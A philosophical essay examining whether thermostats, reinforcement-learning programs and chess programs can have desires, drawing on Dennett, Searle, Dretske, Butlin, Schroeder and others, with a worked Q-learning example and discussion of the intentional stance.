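Searle and Fodor could agree with all this, because they think a machine's states have only the meanings that people give them. Dennett therefore asks about a man called Jones, who has seen horses all his life. Someone takes him to a planet that has no horses but has "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, he may be wrongly thinking that it is a horse or rightly thinking that it is a schmorse. Searle and Fodor hold that there is a fact about which he is thinking, even if nobody can discover it, while Dennett holds that there need be no such fact, just as there is none about the vending machine on its first day in Panama.

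### The robot that guards a sleeper

He argues for treating people in this way with a story about a robot. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Your descendants may not look after the capsule, and a fixed building could be in the path of a new motorway, so you put it inside a giant robot that can find energy, avoid danger and bargain with robots carrying other sleepers. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Some of them may take a century, and another robot may even persuade it to give up protecting you.

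If everything people make has only derived intentionality, then so does this robot, however well it plans, because you built it to keep you alive. But Richard Dawkins has described living things as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection produced bodies and brains that carried genes into the next generation, much as you built a robot to carry you into the twenty-fifth century. Dennett concludes that if the robot's aims are derived, ours are too, from natural selection. Selection has no foresight and represents nothing, so the derivation goes back no further.

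The argument assumes that selection is related to us as you are to the robot, and a defender of intrinsic intentionality can deny this. In Searle's sense, a thing has derived intentionality when its meaning depends on someone's use of it or attitude towards it. French speakers have attitudes to French sentences, but selection has no attitudes to anybody, as Dennett agrees, so we can't derive our intentionality from it in this sense. Selection explains why people get thirsty, but it doesn't follow that their thirst is about water only in a derived sense. Similarly, Nora's parents may have had her so that somebody would take over the family shop, but that doesn't make her want to run it.

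A defender can add that Nora knows she wants tea without having studied her ancestors. Dennett would answer that the robot, which has to keep track of its own states to plan, would report what it wanted just as confidently. Whether those reports would be knowledge is part of the dispute.

The reply about selection seems right to me in one respect that matters for machines, which is that it distinguishes what causes a capacity from what has an aim.

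But it then applies to the robot as well as to Nora. If selection can cause our aims without those aims belonging to it, a robot's aims don't belong to its engineers merely because they built it. Searle would still deny that the robot wants anything, because he thinks it has nothing like the processes by which brains cause consciousness. That may be true, but it is a separate objection from the one about ownership, and would apply equally to a robot that nobody had made.

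Dennett's argument therefore weakens the claim that a machine's aims must belong to its designer more than it supports the claim that human aims are borrowed. It gives little reason to think that a thermostat has aims of its own, because a thermostat never forms a plan that its owner didn't have.

### Swampman

Godfrey-Smith (1998) writes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* that teleosemantic theories are controversial because they hold that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an extreme case in which particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and makes noises that they take for conversation. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so nothing in him has a function that comes from selection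 or learning. On a teleosemantic theory he therefore has no beliefs or desires, so he doesn't want tea even when he puts the kettle on.

Most people find this hard to accept. Swampman lacks some of what Davidson has, since he can't remember a childhood he never had. But when he reaches for the kettle, his hand moves because of the same events in the same sort of brain as Davidson's. If Davidson was conscious, it is natural to suppose that Swampman is too, and that when he looks at a tomato, it seems to him that he sees something red. That experience already seems to be about something.

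Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard accidentally assembles a duplicate of his old car, a Tercel, except that the needle of the "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the amount of petrol changes. Nobody designed this gauge to show anything, so it hasn't failed to do anything, even though we want to call it broken. This is convincing about the gauge but less so about Swampman, because his thirst, if he has any, matters to him, while a gauge matters only to drivers.

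Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions cannot settle the matter. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but was not H₂O would not be water, even if everyone called it water. Similarly, if a state must have a certain history to be a desire, then Swampman's states only resemble desires. The comparison shows how the theory could be true despite the intuition, but chemists had independent evidence that water is H₂O. Supporters of teleosemantics need comparable evidence that history makes a state a desire, and their main evidence is that the theory explains error in ordinary animals.

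If learning can supply content, as Dretske thought, Swampman lacks it only temporarily. Once he has burned his tongue on his first cup of tea and waits for the second to cool, some of his behaviour has the learning history this view requires.

Copying a machine can produce something close to Swampman. After Nora's controller has spent a month learning to respond to cold, the engineer can copy its connections into a new controller, which will behave in exactly the same way from its first day. Unlike Swampman, the copy isn't an accident, because its connections result from what the first controller learned. But it has learned nothing itself, and it got its connections from an engineer, as the wired thermostat did. On a strict interpretation of Dretske's test, the meaning of the sensor's reading can explain the first controller's behaviour, but it can't explain the second's until the second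 has had some training of its own. Someone who finds that absurd can let a copy inherit the original's history, as a chick inherits the results of selection on its ancestors, but then the test no longer requires the system's own learning.

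## What theories of desire require of a machine

After a month of Nora's button presses, the state of the controller's temperature sensor may have come to mean that the room is cold. This doesn't show that the controller wants the room to be warmer. Nora can picture her house on fire without wanting a fire. Theories of desire try to identify what a want involves beyond a representation of the thing wanted. Philosophers developed these theories with people and animals in mind, but we can state each one as a condition and check whether a machine meets it.

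We can test theories of desire on a thermostat or on a program that learns from rewards, but we need to know how such a program works before asking what it wants.

### Two rooms and ten points

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that it is likely to collect more reward in future. The reward can be positive, negative or zero, and the programmers usually decide what earns it. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas compares the problem to that of a baby plover learning to survive by hopping around.

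Suppose a program plays a game with two rooms. In the first room it can go left, which earns 2 points and ends the game, or right, which earns nothing but leads to the second room. There its only move is forward, which earns 10 points and ends the game. The program keeps an estimate of the value of each move, starting at zero. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries another one.

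Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains a common rule for improving such estimates, known as Q-learning. After each move, the program calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, and Q(s, a) is its estimate for the move a that it made in situation s. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best move in the new situation, or zero if the game is over. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The program then changes Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error, here half.

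| Game | Move | Reward | Error | New estimate for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 2 | 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Forward | 10 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | Forward | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |

After three games, the program's estimate is higher for going right than for going left, although going right has never earned a point by itself. With more practice, the estimates approach 2 for left, 9 for right and 10 for forward. A program that learned only from the immediate reward would have settled on going left.

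### Being disposed to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. In this simple form, the theory implies that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Michael Smith defends a stricter version, on which to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango is disposed to look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are.

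The thermostat fits Smith's version poorly. McCarthy credited it with beliefs about whether the room was too cold, but not with any belief about what the heater does. If it is wired to an air conditioner instead, nothing it detects could make it switch to another way of warming the room.

The program does better, because it goes right only while its estimate for going right is the highest. But it is hard to find a separate belief and desire in it. Its estimate of 9 resembles a belief because the program lowers it if the reward is smaller than expected. It also resembles a desire, because the program makes whichever move has the highest estimate. Some philosophers call a state with both directions of fit a "besire", though they disagree about whether such states exist.

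Other programs separate the two jobs. One of Butlin's examples, R-Max, learns one table of where each move leads and another of how much reward to expect in each situation, then searches several moves ahead for the most rewarding sequence. If an engineer changed only the reward table, R-Max would head for a different place, using what it had already learned about where moves lead. Similarly, Janet could stop liking mangoes and still know where the shop is.

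People who write about AI sometimes use "want" in a purely dispositional sense. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives the example of a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. The essay uses the word "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what happens inside the machine. Smith's theory requires such a claim, because the blender would also need beliefs about where the apples are.

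Even with beliefs, a disposition to act may not be enough for desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about a radio's being on. Quinn argued that this disposition could not make the man's actions reasonable even from his own point of view. Roughley's *Wanting\* and Its Symptoms* explains that Quinn thought it lacked an evaluative dimension. The thermostat turns on heaters much as this man turns on radios, so anyone who denies that he wants the radios on should also deny that the thermostat wants anything. But someone could agree that he has no reason to turn them on and still think he wants to, since people with compulsions often say they want to do things they see no point in.

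Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care a great deal about the weather and hope for sun, but cannot act and have no disposition even to try. If they want the sun to come out, wanting doesn't require a disposition to act. A defender of Smith can reply that they only wish for it, as a person might wish never to have been born. But their hope could occupy them as much as any of Janet's desires occupies her, and it seems arbitrary to deny that they want sun just because they cannot act. So we can't conclude that a machine wants nothing merely because it cannot act, although it would be very hard to find out what it wanted.

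### Pleasure and dopamine

Strawson himself favours a theory based on pleasure. On a simple version, to want something to be the case is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Nobody has any reason to think that a thermostat enjoys 20 degrees. The word "reward" might suggest that the program enjoys its ten points, and Carolyn Morillo's theory of human pleasure encourages the comparison. She argued that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Since these releases, together with beliefs, cause action, she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure.

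Experiments on rats count against Morillo's view. In a 1998 study, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to remove almost all the dopamine from parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would not eat on their own. But when the experimenters put a sugar solution into the rats' mouths, they licked their lips as healthy rats do, and they still gaped at a bitter taste. Berridge calls such reactions "liking" and distinguishes them from "wanting", the pull that leads an animal to go after something, which these rats had lost.

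This is strong evidence that pleasure is not the release of dopamine. It is weaker evidence against Strawson, who could say that the rats still want sugar but, like the Weather Watchers, do nothing to get it. A smoker who craves cigarettes long after he has stopped enjoying them is a harder case for Strawson, though he can reply that the smoker is miserable without one. Others object that satisfying a desire normally causes pleasure, which would make the pleasure an effect of satisfying the desire and not the desire itself.

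The timing of rewards is another reason to doubt that a program's reward could be its pleasure. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers a network that processes an input and produces an output, after which a training algorithm adjusts the network according to the reward. By then the network has finished processing the input, so the reward can't affect that processing. If a good feeling about the input has to arise during the processing, the reward comes too late to be that feeling. This objection doesn't apply to every program, because some receive earlier rewards as part of their input and use them to choose their next actions.

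Butlin suggests looking instead for states that pick out something current or imagined and lead a system to repeat, pursue or avoid it, perhaps by influencing further processing rather than causing the action directly. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may have some. One of its networks evaluates possible future positions, and these evaluations affect how likely it is to make the moves that lead there, even when it is no longer learning. The estimates in the two-room game are worse candidates because they determine the move directly, which Butlin thinks makes them more like feelings of motivation. Whether AlphaGo's evaluations feel like anything is a separate question.

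### Seeming good and holding attention

Quinn's man has no sense that it would be good for the radios to be on, and some theories hold that such a sense is the essence of desire. Socrates may have thought that to want something is to believe it good. David Lewis argued that this view leads to inconsistencies in standard decision theory, because a rational person's beliefs and desires change in different ways. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid his argument by treating a desire as an appearance of goodness rather than a belief. Nora may believe that going to the dentist would be good even though the visit doesn't appeal to her at all, much as she may know that two lines are the same length while one still looks longer.

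Nothing in the thermostat makes 20 degrees seem good to it. The program's estimates rank its moves by the points they lead to, but the program doesn't judge whether points are good. This condition may be too strict, since rats also lack a concept of goodness but surely want to get away from cats. If we relax it until rats meet it, for example by requiring only a state that ranks options and guides choice, the program meets it too. Supporters of this theory therefore need a sense of "seems good" that applies to a rat fleeing a cat but not to a table of numbers. Pleasure and fear might supply one, but the theory would then depend on its rival.

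On T. M. Scanlon's account, someone wants a thing if the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, directing her attention to what seem to be reasons for it. The thermostat and the two-room program have no recurring thoughts. A chess program repeatedly returns to a promising line, but it searches for the opponent's best reply as thoroughly as for its own advantage, so the line doesn't stay in a favourable light.

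Scanlon meant directed attention to be sufficient for having a desire, not necessary, so its absence does little to show that a desire is absent. Ben can want new skates for months while hardly thinking about them. It is also unclear why only attention to reasons should count. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will notice strangers discussing the game, though their discussion is no reason for the team to win. Roughley considers directed attention a symptom of desire, which explains both cases better. Katie notices the strangers because she wants her team to win, and Ben can still want the skates during periods when the symptom is absent.

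### Learning as the essence of wanting

Timothy Schroeder looked for a single thing in the brain that explains why desires move people, please them and hold their attention. Like Morillo, he identified it as the reward system, but he thinks pleasure is one of its effects. In his view, the system's own role is to produce a kind of unconscious learning, so to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Dretske had already proposed that desires determine which results an animal learns from.

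A thermostat doesn't want anything, because it doesn't learn. The two-room program learns from reward, but whether it uses a representation to do so depends on which parts of the software count as the program. One part detects that the player has left the second room and awards ten points. If that part belongs to the program, then the program represents getting through the second room and learns from that representation, so it wants to get through. If that part belongs to the game, the program only receives a number. Nora's controller is a stranger case, because the state that represents comfort and drives the learning is in Nora rather than in the controller.

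Schroeder's theory handles the Weather Watchers easily as long as they can learn, but it has the most difficulty with creatures that can only learn. According to Schroeder, such a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding the clouds or being inclined to do anything about either. Most people would say it doesn't want them. Schroeder can answer, as Millikan and Neander did about Swampman, that intuitions cannot settle the matter. But if a creature shows none of desire's familiar features, we can fairly ask why its learning is the same thing as ours.

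On some theories, a desire is any state that plays enough of the usual roles in causing action, pleasure, attention and judgements of what is good, and no single role is essential. The thermostat's states play hardly any of these roles. The program's states play a few, but only to a limited degree, and the theories don't settle whether it has desires because they don't specify how many roles are enough.

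### Agents without desires

Butlin defends the more modest claim that some reinforcement-learning programs are agents with goals. He starts from Dretske's test, which requires a system to learn to respond to an inner state because of what the state indicates. He objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, passes this test. After each guess in training, an algorithm adjusted the network to make the correct label more likely. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when a certain pattern occurred inside it because that pattern went with pictures of pandas, but it was not trying to achieve anything by giving that answer.

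The program's moves in the two-room game determine what situation it faces next, whereas AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next. The program learned to go right because that led to a room where points were available. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value: the system learns using information about how its outputs affect later inputs, and this learning works to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole series of moves. On his view, an agent is a system that learns in this way to produce some of its outputs. Agents have goals because we can explain what the whole system does by how its behavior contributes to later reward. A heart has a function but no goals, because we can't explain its beating in a comparable way.

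A thermostat isn't an agent on this view because it hasn't learned anything. Neither, in general, is a program that chooses between two levers and learns which gives more points, because its choice doesn't change the situation it faces next. So the program in the two-room game would not be an agent if the game had only one room, with 2 points on the left and 10 on the right. Adding the second room is enough to make it one. The difference is small because Butlin is looking for the simplest agents, which are bound to differ only slightly from things that aren't agents.

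Butlin's view is more questionable about copies. Suppose an engineer uses the method that produced AlexNet to train another program to imitate every move of the two-room program. Butlin says that this mimic is not an agent, because its learning did not depend on where the moves led. The original remains an agent even after the engineer switches off its learning. The two programs could then behave identically forever, but only the original would have goals. Butlin accepts this, as he accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. Readers who think that Swampman wants tea when he puts the kettle on will find this hard to accept.

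Butlin later argued in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that systems that use a model to search ahead can even act for reasons, in a sense. But he distinguishes having a goal, as he defines it, from having a goal in mind. So someone can accept that the two-room program is an agent and still deny that it wants its ten points.

### Is reward only a number?

The simplest reason to deny that a program has desires is that its reward is only a number that changes other numbers. An engineer could relabel the ten points as a penalty of minus ten and tell the program to minimise penalties, and it would make the same moves. But the same argument would rule out desire in a rat, because its reward signal is only a chemical. A reward could matter because of what it does, whatever we call it.

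A better objection is that the reward doesn't do what a want does. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a program without becoming what the program values. If programmers reward a robot for picking up litter, the rewards strengthen the routines it uses to recognise litter, go to it and put it away. The trained robot may then seek out litter with no interest in reward. The writer Gwern has replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong.

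The two-room game partly supports both sides. Suppose the program has finished learning, with estimates of 2, 9 and 10, and somebody removes the ten points from the second room. If its learning is still on, the program will go right five more times before its estimate for going right falls below 2 and it starts going left. Over time, its behaviour follows the points. If its learning is off, it will go right for ever, even though the second room no longer has any points. That program isn't pursuing points, and if it wants anything, it wants to go right or to get to the second room. Turner's objection therefore counts against the claim that a program wants points, but leaves open that it wants something else.

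Animals may be similar. De Font Reaulx suggests that the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about a more basic value, which it tries to estimate and pursue. This would help explain how a person can devote her life to proving the Goldbach conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, even though evolution built her to be rewarded for things like calories.

### Something at stake

The program loses nothing by going right for ever. Many people would say that it doesn't want anything, because nothing good or bad can happen to it. John Haugeland said that computers don't give a damn. According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, his reason was that they have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience could enlarge or diminish them. He was discussing what it takes to understand language. For example, someone who had never been embarrassed might miss the point of a story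 about an embarrassing dinner.

Embarrassment may require a sense of self, but wanting in general doesn't seem to. A newborn baby wants milk, presumably without having a sense of self. McShea also argued that a machine of pure logic would care about nothing, but his point was that it would lack the feelings that move people to act, and those don't obviously require a sense of self.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that every living thing has something at stake. An organism constantly replaces the matter it is made of, and it survives only as long as it keeps doing so. As Di Paolo explains in a review of the book, this gives the organism an interest in what happens to it and divides its surroundings into things that help it survive and things that don't. Appetite and fear arose when animals began to move about and had to cross a distance between needing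 something and getting it.

Jonas thought that a goal-seeking machine's purposes are derived and make no difference to the machine's own make-up. A homing torpedo, for example, is no worse off if it misses the ship, and it is destroyed if it hits. A thermostat stays intact whether the room is warm or cold.

Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, connects wants with needs much more closely. He holds that to want something is simply to lack it and need it, where a thing's needs depend on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind. A rusting gear then literally wants oil, and a thirsty geranium wants water. A thermostat wants a new battery when its old one runs down, but it wants a warm room only if being a good thermostat requires having one, and not just switching the heater correctly. Hunter accepts that wanting in this sense is not a mental state, and he allows that "want" may have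 other senses. The question about machines usually concerns one of those other senses, since someone who asks whether a chess program wants to win is not asking whether it lacks something it needs.

Jonas's requirement is also too weak. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it wants nothing. Jonas could reply that an organism, unlike a flame, regulates its exchanges with its surroundings. The enactivists, who explain minds by the activity of living bodies, have developed this reply. In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed that an agent must set itself apart from its surroundings as an individual, produce its own activity, and act according to norms that arise from its own organisation.

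A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low, but it doesn't need to do so to survive. If it fails to reach the dock, it stops, and it will work as well as ever when somebody charges it a month later, whereas a mouse that goes without food for a month dies. To meet Jonas's requirement, a robot would have to be constantly falling apart and rebuilding itself out of whatever it could find. Jonas thought that what mattered about an organism was its form and not any particular material, so it is hard to see why he would deny that such a robot had something at stake.

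It is less clear that a machine has to do all this. Salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die, so at least some of what animals pursue doesn't serve their own survival. Di Paolo notes that Jonas never settled whether such values ultimately derive from metabolism, and that the answer would bear on whether a machine that doesn't metabolise could have purposes of its own. Butlin argues from reproduction that such a machine could at least have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. The argument is that animals have good and bad feelings about things other than staying alive, that a machine could copy the internal processes behind those feelings, and that conscious experiences depend on internal processes. An enactivist would probably reject the last step, arguing that a process in a living body is not the same process when it runs in a machine whose existence isn't at stake.

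### Whether desire needs consciousness

Jonas relied on people's first-hand knowledge of what it is like to be alive and to care about staying alive. Even if he was right, this shows only that some living things are conscious of what is at stake for them, not that every want must be conscious. The claim that desire requires consciousness is a separate premise, which people can add to almost any of these theories.

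Strawson holds that no state can be about anything unless the thing that has it is conscious, and so that nothing can want anything without consciousness. Searle allows unconscious desires only if they could become conscious. The Weather Watchers give some support to tying desire to consciousness, since we credit them with wants entirely because of what they feel, and without feelings they would be hard to tell from plants.

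However, people seem to have many desires they aren't conscious of. Ben still wants his skates while he is asleep. A man who wants a new inkstand may knock over the old one without knowing why he was so clumsy. Some philosophers reply that while Ben is asleep, he has only a disposition to form a desire. But when Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen, a natural explanation is that she already wanted to try new teas, though she wasn't thinking about tea until she saw the tin.

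A more theoretical argument that desires can't be part of experience relies on direction of fit. Experience presents how things are, while a desire concerns how things should be. The argument assumes that all experience is like seeing. Some philosophers think a pleasant feeling is more like a command to have more of the same, and if they are right, an experience can have the same direction of fit as a desire.

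Everyone in these examples is conscious at some point. Ben will wake up, and the man with the inkstand was awake. The examples are evidence against the view that each desire must be conscious, but not against the weaker view that only conscious beings can have desires. Schroeder's theory conflicts with both views, because it allows a creature that cannot feel to want things as long as it can represent and learn. Someone who finds this absurd probably already accepts the weaker view, and will want to know whether a machine is conscious before asking what it wants.

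## Wanting as what the best interpretation ascribes

Theories that tie desire to pleasure, learning or consciousness require us to find something in a machine, or in its past, before we can say that it wants anything. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts instead from the fact that people constantly predict one another, usually correctly, by assuming that everyone has beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, over a wide range of cases, really does have beliefs and desires, because having them is just being predictable in this way.

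### One chess move, predicted three ways

Suppose Nora is playing against a chess program and deliberately leaves a knight where the program's bishop can take it. The bishop is guarding a rook, so if it takes the knight, her queen will take the rook. She wonders whether the program will take the knight.

In principle, Nora could work this out from physics. A person who takes what Dennett calls the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of, what acts on it and the laws of nature. Nora would need to know the state of every transistor in the computer and follow the currents until the screen changed. Nobody could do this before the game ended, but the method would work because the computer obeys the laws of physics.

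A programmer could use the design stance, which ignores the materials and assumes that the computer will work as designed. Suppose the code shows that the program checks each of its own moves and each of Nora's replies, then scores the result by counting pieces, with 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook. Taking the knight gains 3 points and then loses 5, for a score of −2. A quiet move that leaves the bishop on guard scores 0, so the programmer predicts a quiet move.

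Nora hasn't seen the listing. She takes the intentional stance, reasoning that the program has the whole board in front of it and wants to win, and that swapping a rook for a knight is a poor way to win, so it won't take the knight. She can't predict which quiet move the program will make, but she can rule out a great many. Dennett points out that a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

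Each shortcut is also riskier than the method it replaces. If Nora spills tea into the computer, the listing will no longer predict what it does, and only physics will. The intentional stance can fail even when the computer is working perfectly. If the program considered only its own moves, it would count 3 points for the knight, overlook the queen and take the knight. The programmer would have expected this, but Nora would be surprised.

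### The desires a thing ought to have

To use the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent and work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

Dennett's rule is to credit the thing with believing all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A person in a room could easily find out the ratio of spectacles to trousers there, but normally doesn't, because it doesn't matter to anyone. The rule leaves out false beliefs, which need a special explanation. A man may wrongly think there is a snake on the next barstool because he seems to see one. He is right that he seems to see it and that he is in a bar, so even this mistake depends on true beliefs.

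We first ascribe desires that need no further reason, such as those for survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and then desires for whatever the agent believes is the best means to them. An odd or harmful desire needs a special explanation, as a false belief does. We also start by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and weaken that assumption as its behavior falls short.

Language lets us ascribe much more specific desires. Nobody could tell from a man's silent behaviour that he wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half-bottle of white Burgundy, but he can say so. Words can also make a desire look more precise than it was. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked "How many?" The customer had no number in mind, but if he names one, he has told the waiter that he wants exactly that many. An observer can easily make a similar mistake about a language-model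 agent, because its task comes as a sentence. The observer may credit the agent with a desire for exactly what the sentence states, when a vaguer or narrower desire would better predict the commands it issues.

### The lectern that wants to stay where it is

The strategy works, to some extent, on things few people would call thinkers. A clam that has detected danger keeps its shell shut until the danger seems to have passed. In places with late spring storms, gardeners do well to plant apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one, so giving it a better, more obvious path can protect a water pump.

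If this were enough for having desires, everything would have them. Dennett raised the problem in a lecture, using the lectern as his example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

He answers that the interpretation doesn't help anyone predict anything. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to fit. If two porters carry it to a cellar, we can say that it now wants to be in the cellar, or that it still wants to be upstairs but chose not to resist. Nora, by contrast, did not know what the program would do until she considered what it wanted.

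Saying that a rock wants to reach the ground is no more useful than ascribing desires to the lectern, and it may be less useful. If the rock had this desire, we would expect it to roll off a ledge, since the ground is a few inches to one side and then straight down. But the rock stays on the ledge. We could add that it doesn't know about the edge, or isn't intelligent enough to use it, but then we are fitting the explanation to what we have already seen. Newton's law predicts both that the rock will fall and that it will stop at the ledge, without these added assumptions.

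### Who is doing the predicting?

A lodger who knows nothing about wiring may find it useful to think that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, but the engineer who built it doesn't need to. If having a desire depends on whether ascribing it helps someone predict the thermostat's behavior, the thermostat seems to gain or lose a desire depending on who is observing it.

Robert Nozick raised this objection about people. He imagined Martians so clever that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to us. They know the position of every particle on Wall Street and can calculate the closing share prices days ahead without supposing that anyone wants to make money. If we have desires only relative to predictors who need to ascribe them to us, then we have none relative to the Martians.

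Dennett replies that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed is a matter of fact. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone. But there are endlessly many other ways to order the shares, such as dialling with the other hand or having a colleague place the order, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. Martians who don't see that these ways are interchangeable have missed something about Wall Street, however well they predict.

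In another of Dennett's stories, Mrs Gardner answers her telephone and asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine, since he is coming home within the hour with his boss. A human listener predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating, among much else, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a crash. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian. Dennett adds that if the Martians make predictions and discuss them with each other, they must see themselves as having beliefs and desires, so they have the concepts they would need to see the pattern in us.

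This seems to me a good reply about stockbrokers, but it gives less support to the claim that thermostats want things. The engineer knows the temperatures at which the heater turns on and off. Her rule covers the open window and the candle by the sensor, and it is about as short as the lodger's remark about what the thermostat wants, so she isn't missing a pattern that the lodger has found. No comparably short rule describes how the stockbroker's fingers move. The objection can therefore be met by asking what an ascription captures that simpler descriptions leave out, and the lodger and the engineer ought to agree on the answer.

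### A shorter description than the full record

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say more exactly when a pattern is really there. His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Every row starts with ten black dots and then alternates between ten white and ten black, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message gives the rule and lists any dots that break it. Suppose the rule takes 100 bits to state and nine dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of the 900 dots, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the whole message takes 190. The saving shrinks as the number of stray dots rises, and if the picture is pure noise there is no saving.

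On this account, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it." People with normal eyesight see the bars at once. They might not notice them if the same dots were written as a string of letters and digits, but the bars would still be there.

Passing this test is not enough for having a desire. A minute-by-minute record of whether a heater was on takes 10,080 bits for a week, and anyone who has the temperatures can replace nearly all of it with the engineer's rule. The formula S = ½gt² shortens the record of a falling rock just as well. Both patterns are real, but neither description involves wanting anything. A desire is real in this sense only if the description that shortens the record is in terms of beliefs and desires.

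Dennett finds such a case in the Game of Life, a grid of square cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape and drift across the grid. Others destroy gliders that run into them. Such parts could in principle be used to build a computer that can run any program, including one that plays chess. A self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

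Anyone can predict this screen perfectly by applying the rule to every cell at every tick. An observer who recognises the gliders can skip most of that work, but may be wrong if stray debris drifts into the machinery. An observer who realises that the thing is playing chess can work out the best move for White and predict the next stream of gliders from it, without calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who knew only the rule would not know that a game was going on, even though the rule is the whole of this world's physics.

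In this sense, what the chess player wants is objective. The shorter description exists even if nobody thinks of it, and anyone who says the player is trying to lose will make bad predictions. But the account allows more than one correct answer. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with fewer errors. If they choose their odds sensibly, both get rich, and there may be no reason to call one pattern real and the other an illusion. Similarly, two interpretations of what someone wants might differ in detail but predict what she does equally well, and then no further fact would decide between them. Dennett thinks this hardly ever matters for creatures as complicated as people.

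Critics have found it hard to say how real this makes desires. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points, not bits of matter. He also defines his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost, which is just as exact as a centre of gravity but useless. If desires are real because they are useful abstractions, we still need to know whether their usefulness comes from something in the agent. Millhouse (2021) thinks Dennett left his commitment to realism unclear, and proposes asking instead how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as containing the pattern. On his test, a pattern is well established if a short program can translate the system's states into it. The lectern's desire to stay put might pass even this test, since a single unchanging state is trivial to translate, so we still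 need the requirement that the interpretation predict something new.

### Making the thermostat harder to misread

If we credit a thermostat with a want, it is doubtful that the want is about heat. Dennett first allows it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold and that the boiler is on, but then withdraws most of them. The thermostat has no concept of a boiler. All we can say is that it believes something is too F, wants it less F and does K to bring that about. With different attachments, the same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

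He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if told it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing round the windows.

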